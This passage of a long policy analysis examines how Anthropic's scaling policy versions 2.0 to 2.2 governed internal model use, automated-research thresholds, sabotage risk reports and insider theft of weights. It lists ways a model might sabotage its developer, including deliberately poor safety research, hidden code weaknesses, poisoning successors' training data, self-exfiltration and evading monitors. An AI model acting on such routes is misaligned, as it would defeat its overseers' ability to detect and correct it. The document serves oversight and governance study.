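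The footnote covers only training, so it does not apply when a researcher runs a finished model to study its behaviour, or when an employee has the model write code for training its successor. For uses like these, Anthropic had only the changelog's brief rule on internal use.

Publication also depended on deployment. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model". In a footnote, it said that if it did not deploy the model publicly but went ahead with training or "limited deployments", it would "likely" give the details of its evaluations to a US government body instead. A model that only employees used would fall under this footnote, whether or not their use counted as a limited deployment, so the public might learn nothing about it. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of any model that needed more than ASL-2 protection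 did not depend on deployment. Publication can also come long after a model is first used. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

If Anthropic found that a model already in use needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not supply at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block some answers, pass questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed customers' experience least. The policy set no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the full standard.

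If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one until the company could meet the standard. This was stricter about customer access than version 1.0, which could have let existing customers keep the model with extra safeguards. Anthropic probably meant to withdraw the model only from customers, since both passages are about products, and without the model the red team would have nothing to test and engineers could not check their repairs. But staff could then keep using a model too dangerous for the public, for everyday work as well as repairs. Only deleting the weights, the last resort for security, would certainly end internal use.

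Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to deploy, and the reports and feedback behind it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". For a model above a threshold, they had to do the same before further training. They did not need either body's approval. If internal use counted as deployment, the directors would hear about a new model before employees began to use it. That interpretation is doubtful because Anthropic aimed to reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming due for comprehensive tests, and version 2.0 contains no rule against employees using the model during that month. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to share test results with both bodies promptly, whether or not it planned to deploy.

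### The seven uses under version 2.0

For a model past the weapons threshold, the deployment safeguards for the seven uses were roughly as follows.

| Use | Deployment safeguards | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Public products and the API | The full standard, including red-teaming | What result counts as a pass |
| Everyday use by employees | Access controls and monitoring | Whether these must protect as well as the public safeguards |
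| Outputs generated in training and research | None for training; access controls and monitoring for other research | Whether a run that nobody reads has a user |
| Safety testing with safeguards reduced | Access controls and monitoring | Whether the demand for equivalent assurance applies |
| Access for vetted outsiders | Controls that give equivalent assurance | How to measure equivalence |
| Service through a cloud partner | The same criteria, with documentation of how the model meets them | Whether the partner's own staff count as customers |
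| Autonomous AI research inside the company | Access controls and monitoring, aimed at misuse by people | Whether an AI agent is an internal user |

Anthropic expressly exempted only training among the seven. It reduced the requirements for employees and testers. Autonomous research is the most likely to fall outside the requirements, because Anthropic described "internal users" as employees and an AI agent is not an employee. Access controls would do little about it in any case, because an agent started by an authorised employee already has access.

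The lighter rule for safety testing was unavoidable, because version 2.0 itself required Anthropic to test models without their refusal training.

The status of a cloud partner's own engineers lost the most clarity in version 2.0. Version 1.0 had named distribution partners in its internal usage controls, but in version 2.0 these engineers are not "our employees", and they are "users and customers" only in a loose sense. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to review major partnership contracts for consistency with the policy.

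### The case for tailoring and its critics

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to adjust its safeguards to the people using the model. Access controls were the first of four planned layers of defence. Anthropic gave safety testing as an example of work that might require adjusting the standard safeguards. It would vet potential partners as a "compensating control" for the safeguards it relaxed.

The lighter requirements are sensible where the concern is misuse. A banned stranger can open another account, whereas an employee caught misusing a model will probably lose their job and may face prosecution. Subjecting every internal tool to dozens of hours of expert attacks would also slow research, including research on safeguards. But Anthropic described the vetting only for outside partners, and did not explain how it would decide which employees could use a model without safeguards.

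In 2024, critics mostly complained about the lost detail. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had praised version 1.0 for treating internal deployment like external deployment, called the new ASL-3 Deployment Standard slightly weaker in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He thought it amounted to a promise to argue later that the safeguards were good enough. He accepted that companies can't easily choose the right safeguards years in advance. But such a promise does little to constrain a company, so it matters a great deal who judges the argument. In version 2.0, the judges were mainly the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside audits.

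He also noticed that Anthropic had narrowed "containment" to "security" and said almost nothing about models that steal their own weights or scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend). For internal use, this gap matters more than the weaker red-teaming rule, because a scheming model would have its best opportunities in a company's own research.

A critic from SaferAI, whom participants quoted in the same discussion, objected that Anthropic had replaced specific measures with objectives that it would later claim to have met. The critic had expected the policy to become more precise as the company gained experience. Stein-Perlman agreed that version 2.0 was vaguer but doubted that version 1.0 had ever been very precise. Another participant persuaded him that looser commitments were better in the parallel changes to the Security Standard, because nobody yet knew which measures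 would work best. He still thought strong commitments of this kind needed outside audits. SaferAI's objection is more convincing for internal use, because the commitment to "at least 30 days" was precise and Anthropic could keep it without predicting the future of AI.

In 2025, several writers turned to internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, but an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it. Thieves may take it, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may sabotage research. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to monitor that use. It cited OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies as examples that relied too much on testing before public release. Anthropic's version 2.0 handled theft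 better than those policies, because the Security Standard could halt training. But it did not meet METR's request for tests before widespread internal use, since it tied tests to a model's growth in ability rather than to when employees first used it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that people should assume a company cannot see all the ways its models are used internally unless it specifically says it can. He wanted companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs such as scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. Anthropic had promised much the same for ASL-3 models in 2023 and dropped the commitment a year later. Adler thought monitoring was necessary even in a company that fully trusts its employees. A model that helps write the security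 code meant to contain it could weaken that code even if the engineer using it is honest. This is a serious problem for any rule based on trusted users, because vetting the engineer doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted Anthropic's definition of Deployment Standards as evidence that covering internal deployment would be consistent with what companies had already promised. Yet it concluded that there was "no governance of internal deployment" in the industry. That is too sweeping if it includes employees' misuse of Anthropic's models, for which version 2.0 did have limited rules. But the report set most kinds of misuse aside and concentrated on scheming models in automated research and on small groups using AI to seize power. It was largely right about Anthropic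 on scheming, which the company's Deployment Standard did not address.

Their recommendations for internal use were much more detailed than Version 2.0. Companies would test a model for scheming before giving it to staff. A written policy would state who could use it and for what, so that security researchers might have full access and the sales department little or none. The company might also cap the share of critical code that a model could write by itself. An independent board would decide whether to deploy the model internally. Version 2.0 made no comparable distinctions among employees.

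Anthropic's staff replied to some of the criticism in 2024, but not to the criticism about internal use. One employee wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that no outside organisation seemed able to carry out audits yet, and that Anthropic had committed to seeking comments from external experts. A METR employee answered that METR did have limited capacity, but that AI companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The METR employee added that some kinds of oversight, such as placing one of METR's staff inside a company to observe its procedures, would take METR much less work than a full evaluation.

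## The AI research thresholds (2024 to early 2026): no deployment standard required

A company can automate its AI research without releasing anything to customers, so Anthropic's thresholds for automated research concern a mostly internal use. Yet from October 2024 to February 2026, none of these thresholds required a stronger Deployment Standard.

The safeguards on use were missing because these thresholds did not require them. Anthropic did call internal use deployment. In a report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) wrote of "deployment within Anthropic" and expected a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage by its models to come from it. A model is likely to get powerful tools and permissions there earlier than anywhere else, and it has large amounts of computing power within reach. Sabotage there could also do the most to change how AI develops.

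### From one threshold to two

In version 2.0, a model reached the research threshold if it could either fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic feared that either ability would lead to rapid and unpredictable advances in AI. For such a model, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected to need a higher one, strong enough to keep the weights from a hostile state. It also expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". In a footnote, it put off the details until a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

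Anthropic split the threshold in two in version 2.1, released in March 2025. AI R&D-4 covered the criterion about an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5 covered the one about dramatic acceleration. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic now firmly required the affirmative case as well as the ASL-3 Security Standard. It no longer expected to need protection against states, and it dropped the phrase about accountability. For AI R&D-5, it required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop thieves with a state's resources, and expected to require an affirmative case.

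Anthropic also quantified dramatic acceleration. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training had contributed perhaps threefold (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such progress in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35) in the effective compute of the world's most capable model.

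| Threshold in version 2.1 | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Affirmative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | No |
| CBRN-4 (substantial help to a state's weapons programme) | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | No |
| AI R&D-4 | No upgrade | ASL-3 | Yes |
| AI R&D-5 | No upgrade | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

Version 2.2 has the same entries, so they stayed in force until February 2026. The numbering is confusing because a model at AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security, yet Anthropic sometimes called AI R&D-4 the "ASL-4" threshold.

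Anthropic did not explain why the research thresholds left out the Deployment Standard. The most likely reason is that it had designed the standard to stop people from misusing a model, whereas with automated research it was worried partly about theft and partly about the model's own behaviour.

None of these safeguards limited speed, which was the danger Anthropic had named in version 2.0. Anthropic could have used a perfectly obedient model to multiply the pace of its research with no extra limits on how it did so. The testing schedule limited speed indirectly, because Anthropic had to repeat its full tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. If all the growth counted towards that trigger, tests would be due about every ten weeks at the AI R&D-5 pace, instead of every twenty. Anthropic allowed about a month for each round of tests.

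### An example with thousands of research agents

Suppose that a model has crossed AI R&D-4 but is well below CBRN-3. Anthropic runs it as several thousand agents that plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Nobody outside the company has access. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have needed:

- the ASL-3 Security Standard, to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees
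- an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels
- the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, which applied to all its models
- a further round of tests, to confirm that the model was far enough below AI R&D-5 and the other higher thresholds
- a notice to a US government body that the model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

It would not have needed:

- a map of the ways in which somebody could misuse the agents
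- several layers of defence against that misuse
- criteria for deciding which employees could run agents with reduced safeguards
- a statement in advance of what evidence would show that the agents were operating safely
- a limit on the number of agents, or on how much they could do without human review.

Adding the ASL-3 Deployment Standard would have supplied everything on the second list except the limit on agents. But those measures would have been aimed at the ability that had crossed the threshold and at people trying to misuse it. It is hard to say what they would mean for AI research, where misuse looks much like ordinary use. A classifier can recognise an employee's request for help with a nerve agent, but it may not be able to distinguish an AI agent fixing a bug in a training program from one introducing a bug, since either might change a single line.

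If the model had also crossed CBRN-3, the agents would have been subject to access controls and monitoring designed to catch people seeking weapons as well. This is close to what happened after May 2025, when Anthropic began applying both ASL-3 standards to its most capable models because of the weapons threshold.

### Whether the affirmative case fills the gap

Anthropic could answer that the affirmative case is in effect a deployment safeguard. The policy lists monitoring "and other safeguards" among the evidence for the case. If the agents are too dangerous to run without monitoring, Anthropic cannot make the case without monitoring them.

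This argument is good, within limits. The affirmative case also addresses the right danger, which is a model that works against the company. None of the Deployment Standard's seven criteria covers that danger. For the thousands of agents, a strong affirmative case would probably give better protection than the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

The policy says too little about what makes an affirmative case strong. Anthropic promised to describe the evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, the mitigations, and Anthropic's overall reasoning, but only "as relevant". It could leave out monitoring if it judged the evidence of good alignment sufficient. Version 2.1 sets out several pages of criteria for the Deployment and Security Standards but none for the affirmative case, and it does not define an acceptable level of risk from misaligned models. The case also need only address the model's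 own goals, so it would not cover a manager who ordered obedient agents to do something terrible.

The deadline for the affirmative case is also unclear. The case is in the table of Required Safeguards, which had to be in place before Anthropic could deploy or store a model past a threshold. On this reading, it had to be ready before employees started using the agents. But in February 2026, Anthropic said it had to develop the case "once models cross" the threshold, which suggests that the writing could start afterwards. And since the ASL-3 Security Standard alone was enough to continue training, Anthropic could argue that it was free to train a stronger successor before finishing the case.

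As with the other safeguards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have judged whether the affirmative case was good enough, and no outsider had to agree. The case could lead Anthropic to adopt strong safeguards on internal use, but it did not commit the company to any particular safeguard.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic had never written a complete affirmative case and knew of no other developer that had. On 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues announced a trial run in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a "risk report" because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that Anthropic had achieved a level fixed in advance. A complete affirmative case would also have had to show that the risk was acceptable. According to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the work took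 six months and required information from hundreds of people.

The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic extended the conclusions to Opus 4.1 but not to two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The report covers only harm that a model itself largely causes, not deliberate misuse by people, so it does not assess whether an employee could get a model's help with a weapon.

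Anthropic examined nine ways in which sabotage might prepare the ground for a catastrophe, and seven of them begin inside the company. A model might:

- do safety research badly on purpose
- tamper with a few important experiments
- hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- corrupt the training data of its successors
- leak the company's secrets
- copy its own weights to an outside computer
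- run an unauthorised copy of itself on Anthropic's systems.

The other two concern sabotage at rival AI developers and in major governments.

Anthropic based its argument on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. To test the second claim, researchers gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 was allowed to reason in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

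Anthropic's argument also relied on how it used the model internally. It used Claude widely for research, but people took part in and reviewed every critical part. Anthropic estimated that deliberately poor work by the model was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It expected this reassurance to weaken as it built agents to automate safety research.

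Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but warned that it could rise substantially if the model became more capable, its goals looked less benign, or the company's safeguards weakened. Bowman later said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. This supports the argument that an honest affirmative case would in practice require some monitoring of internal use, and it means that Anthropic's conclusion depended on safeguards that AI R&D-4 did not prescribe.

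METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reached the same conclusion about the risk. METR saw the unredacted report and other confidential evidence, questioned employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. It thought the redactions were justified. Its main disagreement was about the model's ability to hide its reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts, though it considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

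The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* found the report's conclusion unsurprising but called the report "a big deal as a matter of precedent", because no developer had made anything so close to a safety case before. The report set less of a precedent for timing, since Anthropic published it five months after releasing Opus 4 in May and the evidence mostly stopped at 20 August. This broke no rule, because the model was below AI R&D-4 and the policy did not require a report. But if a company took as long over a real affirmative case, it would have to either keep a finished model idle for months or let its staff use the model in the meantime.

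### The pledge made with Claude Opus 4.5

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), the test report published with the model, reports that Anthropic determined the model had crossed neither AI R&D-4 nor CBRN-4. By then, Anthropic was finding such determinations difficult and subjective. To avoid relying on them alone, it pledged to write a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, understood this to mean that Anthropic would in practice treat future models as if they had crossed the threshold for autonomy.

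The pledge was sensible, because when nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to do what the threshold would require. But Anthropic made the pledge in a system card and did not amend the policy, so it could presumably have dropped or changed the pledge without its board's approval.

The wording of the pledge also varied slightly. In the first edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it applied to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic corrected this a few days later to "all future frontier models", to match the original. Its policy page referred to frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. The word "frontier" might exclude a specialised model built only for internal research, and "clearly" leaves room for argument about a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

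### Claude Opus 4.6 and the finding of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4 and published the sabotage risk report it had promised. The company admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

The evidence for the finding was thin. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote "Yikes" but thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, and added that every other company's system was worse.

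Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to run tests that gave strong evidence that a model lacked the relevant skills. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. It's hard to see how a survey of 16 people met that requirement. The practical consequences were probably small, though, because the model already had ASL-3 protections and the sabotage report was Anthropic's attempt at the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would also have required.

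Like the pilot, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 excludes harm in which people's intentional actions play a central role. It describes much heavier internal use than the pilot did. Anthropic's staff were using the model for coding, generating data and other work across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, and in some settings it ran with no human operator. The report lists eight routes to catastrophe, six of them inside the company. Leaking secrets is no longer among them, although Anthropic had considered it the least well controlled danger in the pilot.

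The conclusion was again "very low but not negligible", but some of the support for it had weakened. In 2025, Anthropic had counted its limited dependence on AI for safety research as a moderate protection against AI doing deliberately poor work. It now called this protection weak, and thought that such work could make an experiment take up to four times as long. It acknowledged that its automatic monitoring did not cover every internal use and had not been tested from end to end. A standard for internal use might have required Anthropic to fix these limitations, but under AI R&D-4 it could just report them.

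Anthropic also listed conditions under which the report's reasoning might no longer apply. One was a critical safety or security research function in which the model did nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviewed it in depth. The thousands of agents in the example could easily meet that condition. Anthropic thought sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on the monitoring. It expected models about as capable as its own research scientists to be used this way. The report on Opus 4.6 therefore could not have served as the affirmative case for a model that actually automated the research.

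The order of events was much the same as in 2025, but the gaps were shorter. Anthropic first used Opus 4.6 internally, then released it, and published the report a few days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a version of the report that METR received on 3 March, after Anthropic had replaced the policy with version 3.0.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections. It did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It also doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would have exposed hidden goals, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. Anthropic had found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when instructed to, but it later told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably inflated the result. METR recorded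 its view as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would have no such evidence about a model that Anthropic kept for its own research.

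## Version 2.2 (May 2025): which employees the security standard covers

The Security Standard in Anthropic's policy covered theft of a model's weights, which would let the thief run the model elsewhere. In version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic did not change its rules on misuse, such as an employee asking a dangerous model for help with a weapon, which the Deployment Standard covered.

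A researcher with direct access to the weights might run the model on Anthropic's own machines while bypassing the software that contains the classifiers. This is not theft in the usual sense, because the weights stay on those machines. It is presumably misuse, but access controls will not stop somebody who already has access.

### The old footnote and the new one

The ASL-3 Security Standard covered theft by Anthropic's own employees, but a footnote limited that coverage. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 reduced the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

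Anthropic also defined basic insider risk as risk from someone who has no persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

The policy therefore classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic insider if they can't get access to the relevant servers. An engineer who can request an hour on one of those servers is a sophisticated insider, even if they know nothing about espionage. The definitions overlap, because an employee who has no access today but could request it fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude such people, because it mentioned requests.

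| Employee | Misuses the model | Steals the weights, before 14 May 2025 | Steals the weights, from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Security Standard |
| Has access or can request it | Deployment Standard | Security Standard, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Out of scope |

The exclusion of state-compromised insiders changed little. The main text already excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, including through "insider compromise", because further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason does not apply to an employee acting alone or to a criminal gang. A model at CBRN-3 may help a disgruntled programmer a lot, even if it adds little to what a state with its own weapons laboratories can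 do. Anthropic therefore gave a different reason for excluding these people at each of its two main thresholds.

### The weapons threshold: jailbreaks and theft

For CBRN-3, Anthropic was worried about "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, too few to affect the risk significantly.

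The argument depends on how many people have access. Suppose one person in a million would build a biological weapon with a model's help. A jailbreak that spreads to ten million users would reach about ten such people, whereas a few hundred employees would almost certainly include none.

But the comparison assumes that the thief keeps the weights. A thief who publishes or sells them could reach the same ten million people. Theft may well be less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic could not undo it, whereas it can repair a jailbreak and aimed to do so within days to weeks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the new safeguards published about a week after the amendment, explained that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its concerns about weapons.

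If jailbreaks are the main danger, the Deployment Standard matters more, at least for public products, which have most of the users. But for internal use, Anthropic could cite the small number of employees to justify light safeguards against both misuse and theft. Version 2.2 kept the existing access controls and monitoring for internal use and added no requirement to make up for the weaker protection against theft.

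### The research threshold: sabotage and theft

For AI R&D-4, Anthropic wrote that the threats "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems. That is a reasonable description of the danger but an odd reason to relax the Security Standard, because AI R&D-4 required that standard and no upgrade to the Deployment Standard. By this reasoning, the main safeguard Anthropic had specified in detail for this threshold was mostly aimed at the wrong danger. Only the affirmative case dealt directly with sabotage. If anything, the argument was a reason to add safeguards on internal use.

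It was also a change of mind, because in earlier versions Anthropic had treated theft of such a model as a serious danger.

An AI agent working as a researcher may have access to systems that process weights, but Anthropic did not state whether an AI could be an "insider" under the new definitions. If it could, this agent would be a sophisticated insider and therefore out of scope. If it couldn't, the agent would not belong to any group the standard covered, since those groups all consist of people. Either way, the Security Standard did not clearly require protection against a model that copies its own weights.

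### The timing and the first criticism

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025, eight days after the amendment took effect. On its policy page, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision".

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". "Quietly" is a little harsh, since Anthropic published the change with a comparison of the two texts and an explanation, and Greenblatt gave it credit for this. But Anthropic did not explain why it had made the change that week.

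Greenblatt doubted that the revision was minor. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could access those systems. He guessed that they included any means of working with the weights other than a tightly restricted interface. If so, the exclusion might cover a high proportion of the technical staff.

He also pointed out that outside criminals often break in by hacking an insider and using their access. A company that can't stop its own engineers from stealing the weights may therefore struggle to stop organised cybercriminals, whom the standard still covered. The change also deprives employees of a simple way to check the company's security, which is to ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

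Greenblatt rejected both of Anthropic's reasons, though he had some sympathy with the reason about weapons. He argued that as models become more valuable, people will have other motives for stealing them, and a stolen model may spread widely. His objection to the reason about AI research was stronger. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher might greatly speed up the work of a less careful developer who stole it. The ASL-3 Security Standard also had to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not require anything stronger until AI was accelerating research about fivefold. The objection is convincing because the danger of sabotage inside Anthropic does not reduce the danger of theft.

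His most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had already broken its policy. He asked why it would lower the standard if the controls it had ready met the old one. He acknowledged innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that were good enough but too expensive to keep, or a late security assessment might have found a weakness that Anthropic then covered with temporary measures. The policy allowed such measures.

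Anthropic was obliged to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, even though it described them as a precaution. It admitted that it could not rule out the need for them, and the policy then required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove a breach. Greenblatt did not think that temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He was more concerned that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

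In the same thread, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt partly defended late changes. He argued that a company may understand a risk better as the decisive moment approaches, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. He conceded that biased judgement would produce the same pattern and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Greenblatt replied that safety policies are useful largely because people can criticise them in advance, which they can't do if a company weakens a policy just as it comes into use. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested a public comment period before changes take effect. Even a two-week period would have delayed this amendment until after the release of Opus 4, unless Anthropic had delayed the model too.

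### Whether "insiders" include the staff of cloud companies

Six months later, Anthropic's staff used the amendment to answer a different accusation. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the company was probably in breach of its security standard because Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran Claude in their data centres. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought that such a team at one of these three companies could extract the weights if a senior executive ordered it to, since it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He saw only about a 6% chance that any of the companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on the attackers' motives.

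Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also considered the scenario out of scope under the amendment. He took "insiders" to include people at other companies who had authorised access, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

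Habryka found this interpretation unnatural, as did the people he had consulted. He had expected the standard to exclude 50 to 100 people, but he thought Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. Under that definition, the standard still covers a data-centre technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to access the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he wasn't familiar with all the details, and Habryka doubted that the protection was so strong.

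Anthropic's definition, however, refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to the weights themselves. The amendment was meant to distinguish between two groups of insiders, but its wording left Anthropic's own staff unsure where the line was. Karnofsky said he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why Anthropic had worded it that way, and promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

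### What still protected the weights from an employee with access

The amendment reduced what Anthropic had to demonstrate but did not require the company to switch off any controls. In May 2025, an employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. Anthropic also monitored access to the weights and set decoys for intruders.

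Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems. Because model weights are large, such limits make them slow to copy. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, for example, copying them out would take about 28 hours, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic did not publish its actual limits, and it expected to need lower ones before undetected theft became very difficult.

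Two-party approval is most useful against the people Anthropic had excluded from the standard, since only they can request access. Anthropic still had reason to keep it, because the standard also covered criminals who hijacked an employee's account. But an insider is harder to stop than a hacker with a stolen password, because the insider has the physical key, knows which reasons a colleague will accept, and can wait until a legitimate task requires access. Two employees working together could defeat the approval step.

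After the amendment, Anthropic no longer had to show in its Safeguards Report that these controls would stop such a person. It repeated a general commitment, with no deadline, to strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied Opus 4, includes a similar promise about "more sophisticated insider threats".

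The deployment rules did little to close the gap. They offered no protection once the weights had left the company. Before then, monitoring of internal use might detect an employee asking for help with a weapon, but the new ASL-3 deployment measures covered only weapons-related misuse, so they were not designed to detect an employee asking how to get a large file past a network limit. An employee with direct access to the weights might not need to use a monitored interface at all, and version 2.2 did not specify how much internal use Anthropic had to monitor.

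## Claude Opus 4 (May 2025): the ASL-3 deployment standard put into practice

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. New classifiers blocked help with biological weapons, whether customers used the model directly or through a cloud partner, and vetted customers could get exemptions. Anthropic published two reports on the safeguards but did not explain in either which deployment safeguards applied to its own employees, who had been using the model before release.

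### Why Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution

Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it could neither confirm nor rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. In one trial, outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the 2.8 threshold, but each group had only eight to ten people and the margins of error were wide.

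Two long virology tasks gave more worrying results. Anthropic treated a score above 80% as evidence that a model needed ASL-3 and a score below 50% as evidence that it did not. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, multiplied participants' scores by only 1.7, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2, without the new safeguards.

Anthropic had made its decision before these results. According to its report on activating the safeguards, it had decided after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protection even if tests had not shown a need for it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and expected to improve them with practice. In the announcement, Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. The policy required it to keep them until then.

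### What Anthropic took the standard to require

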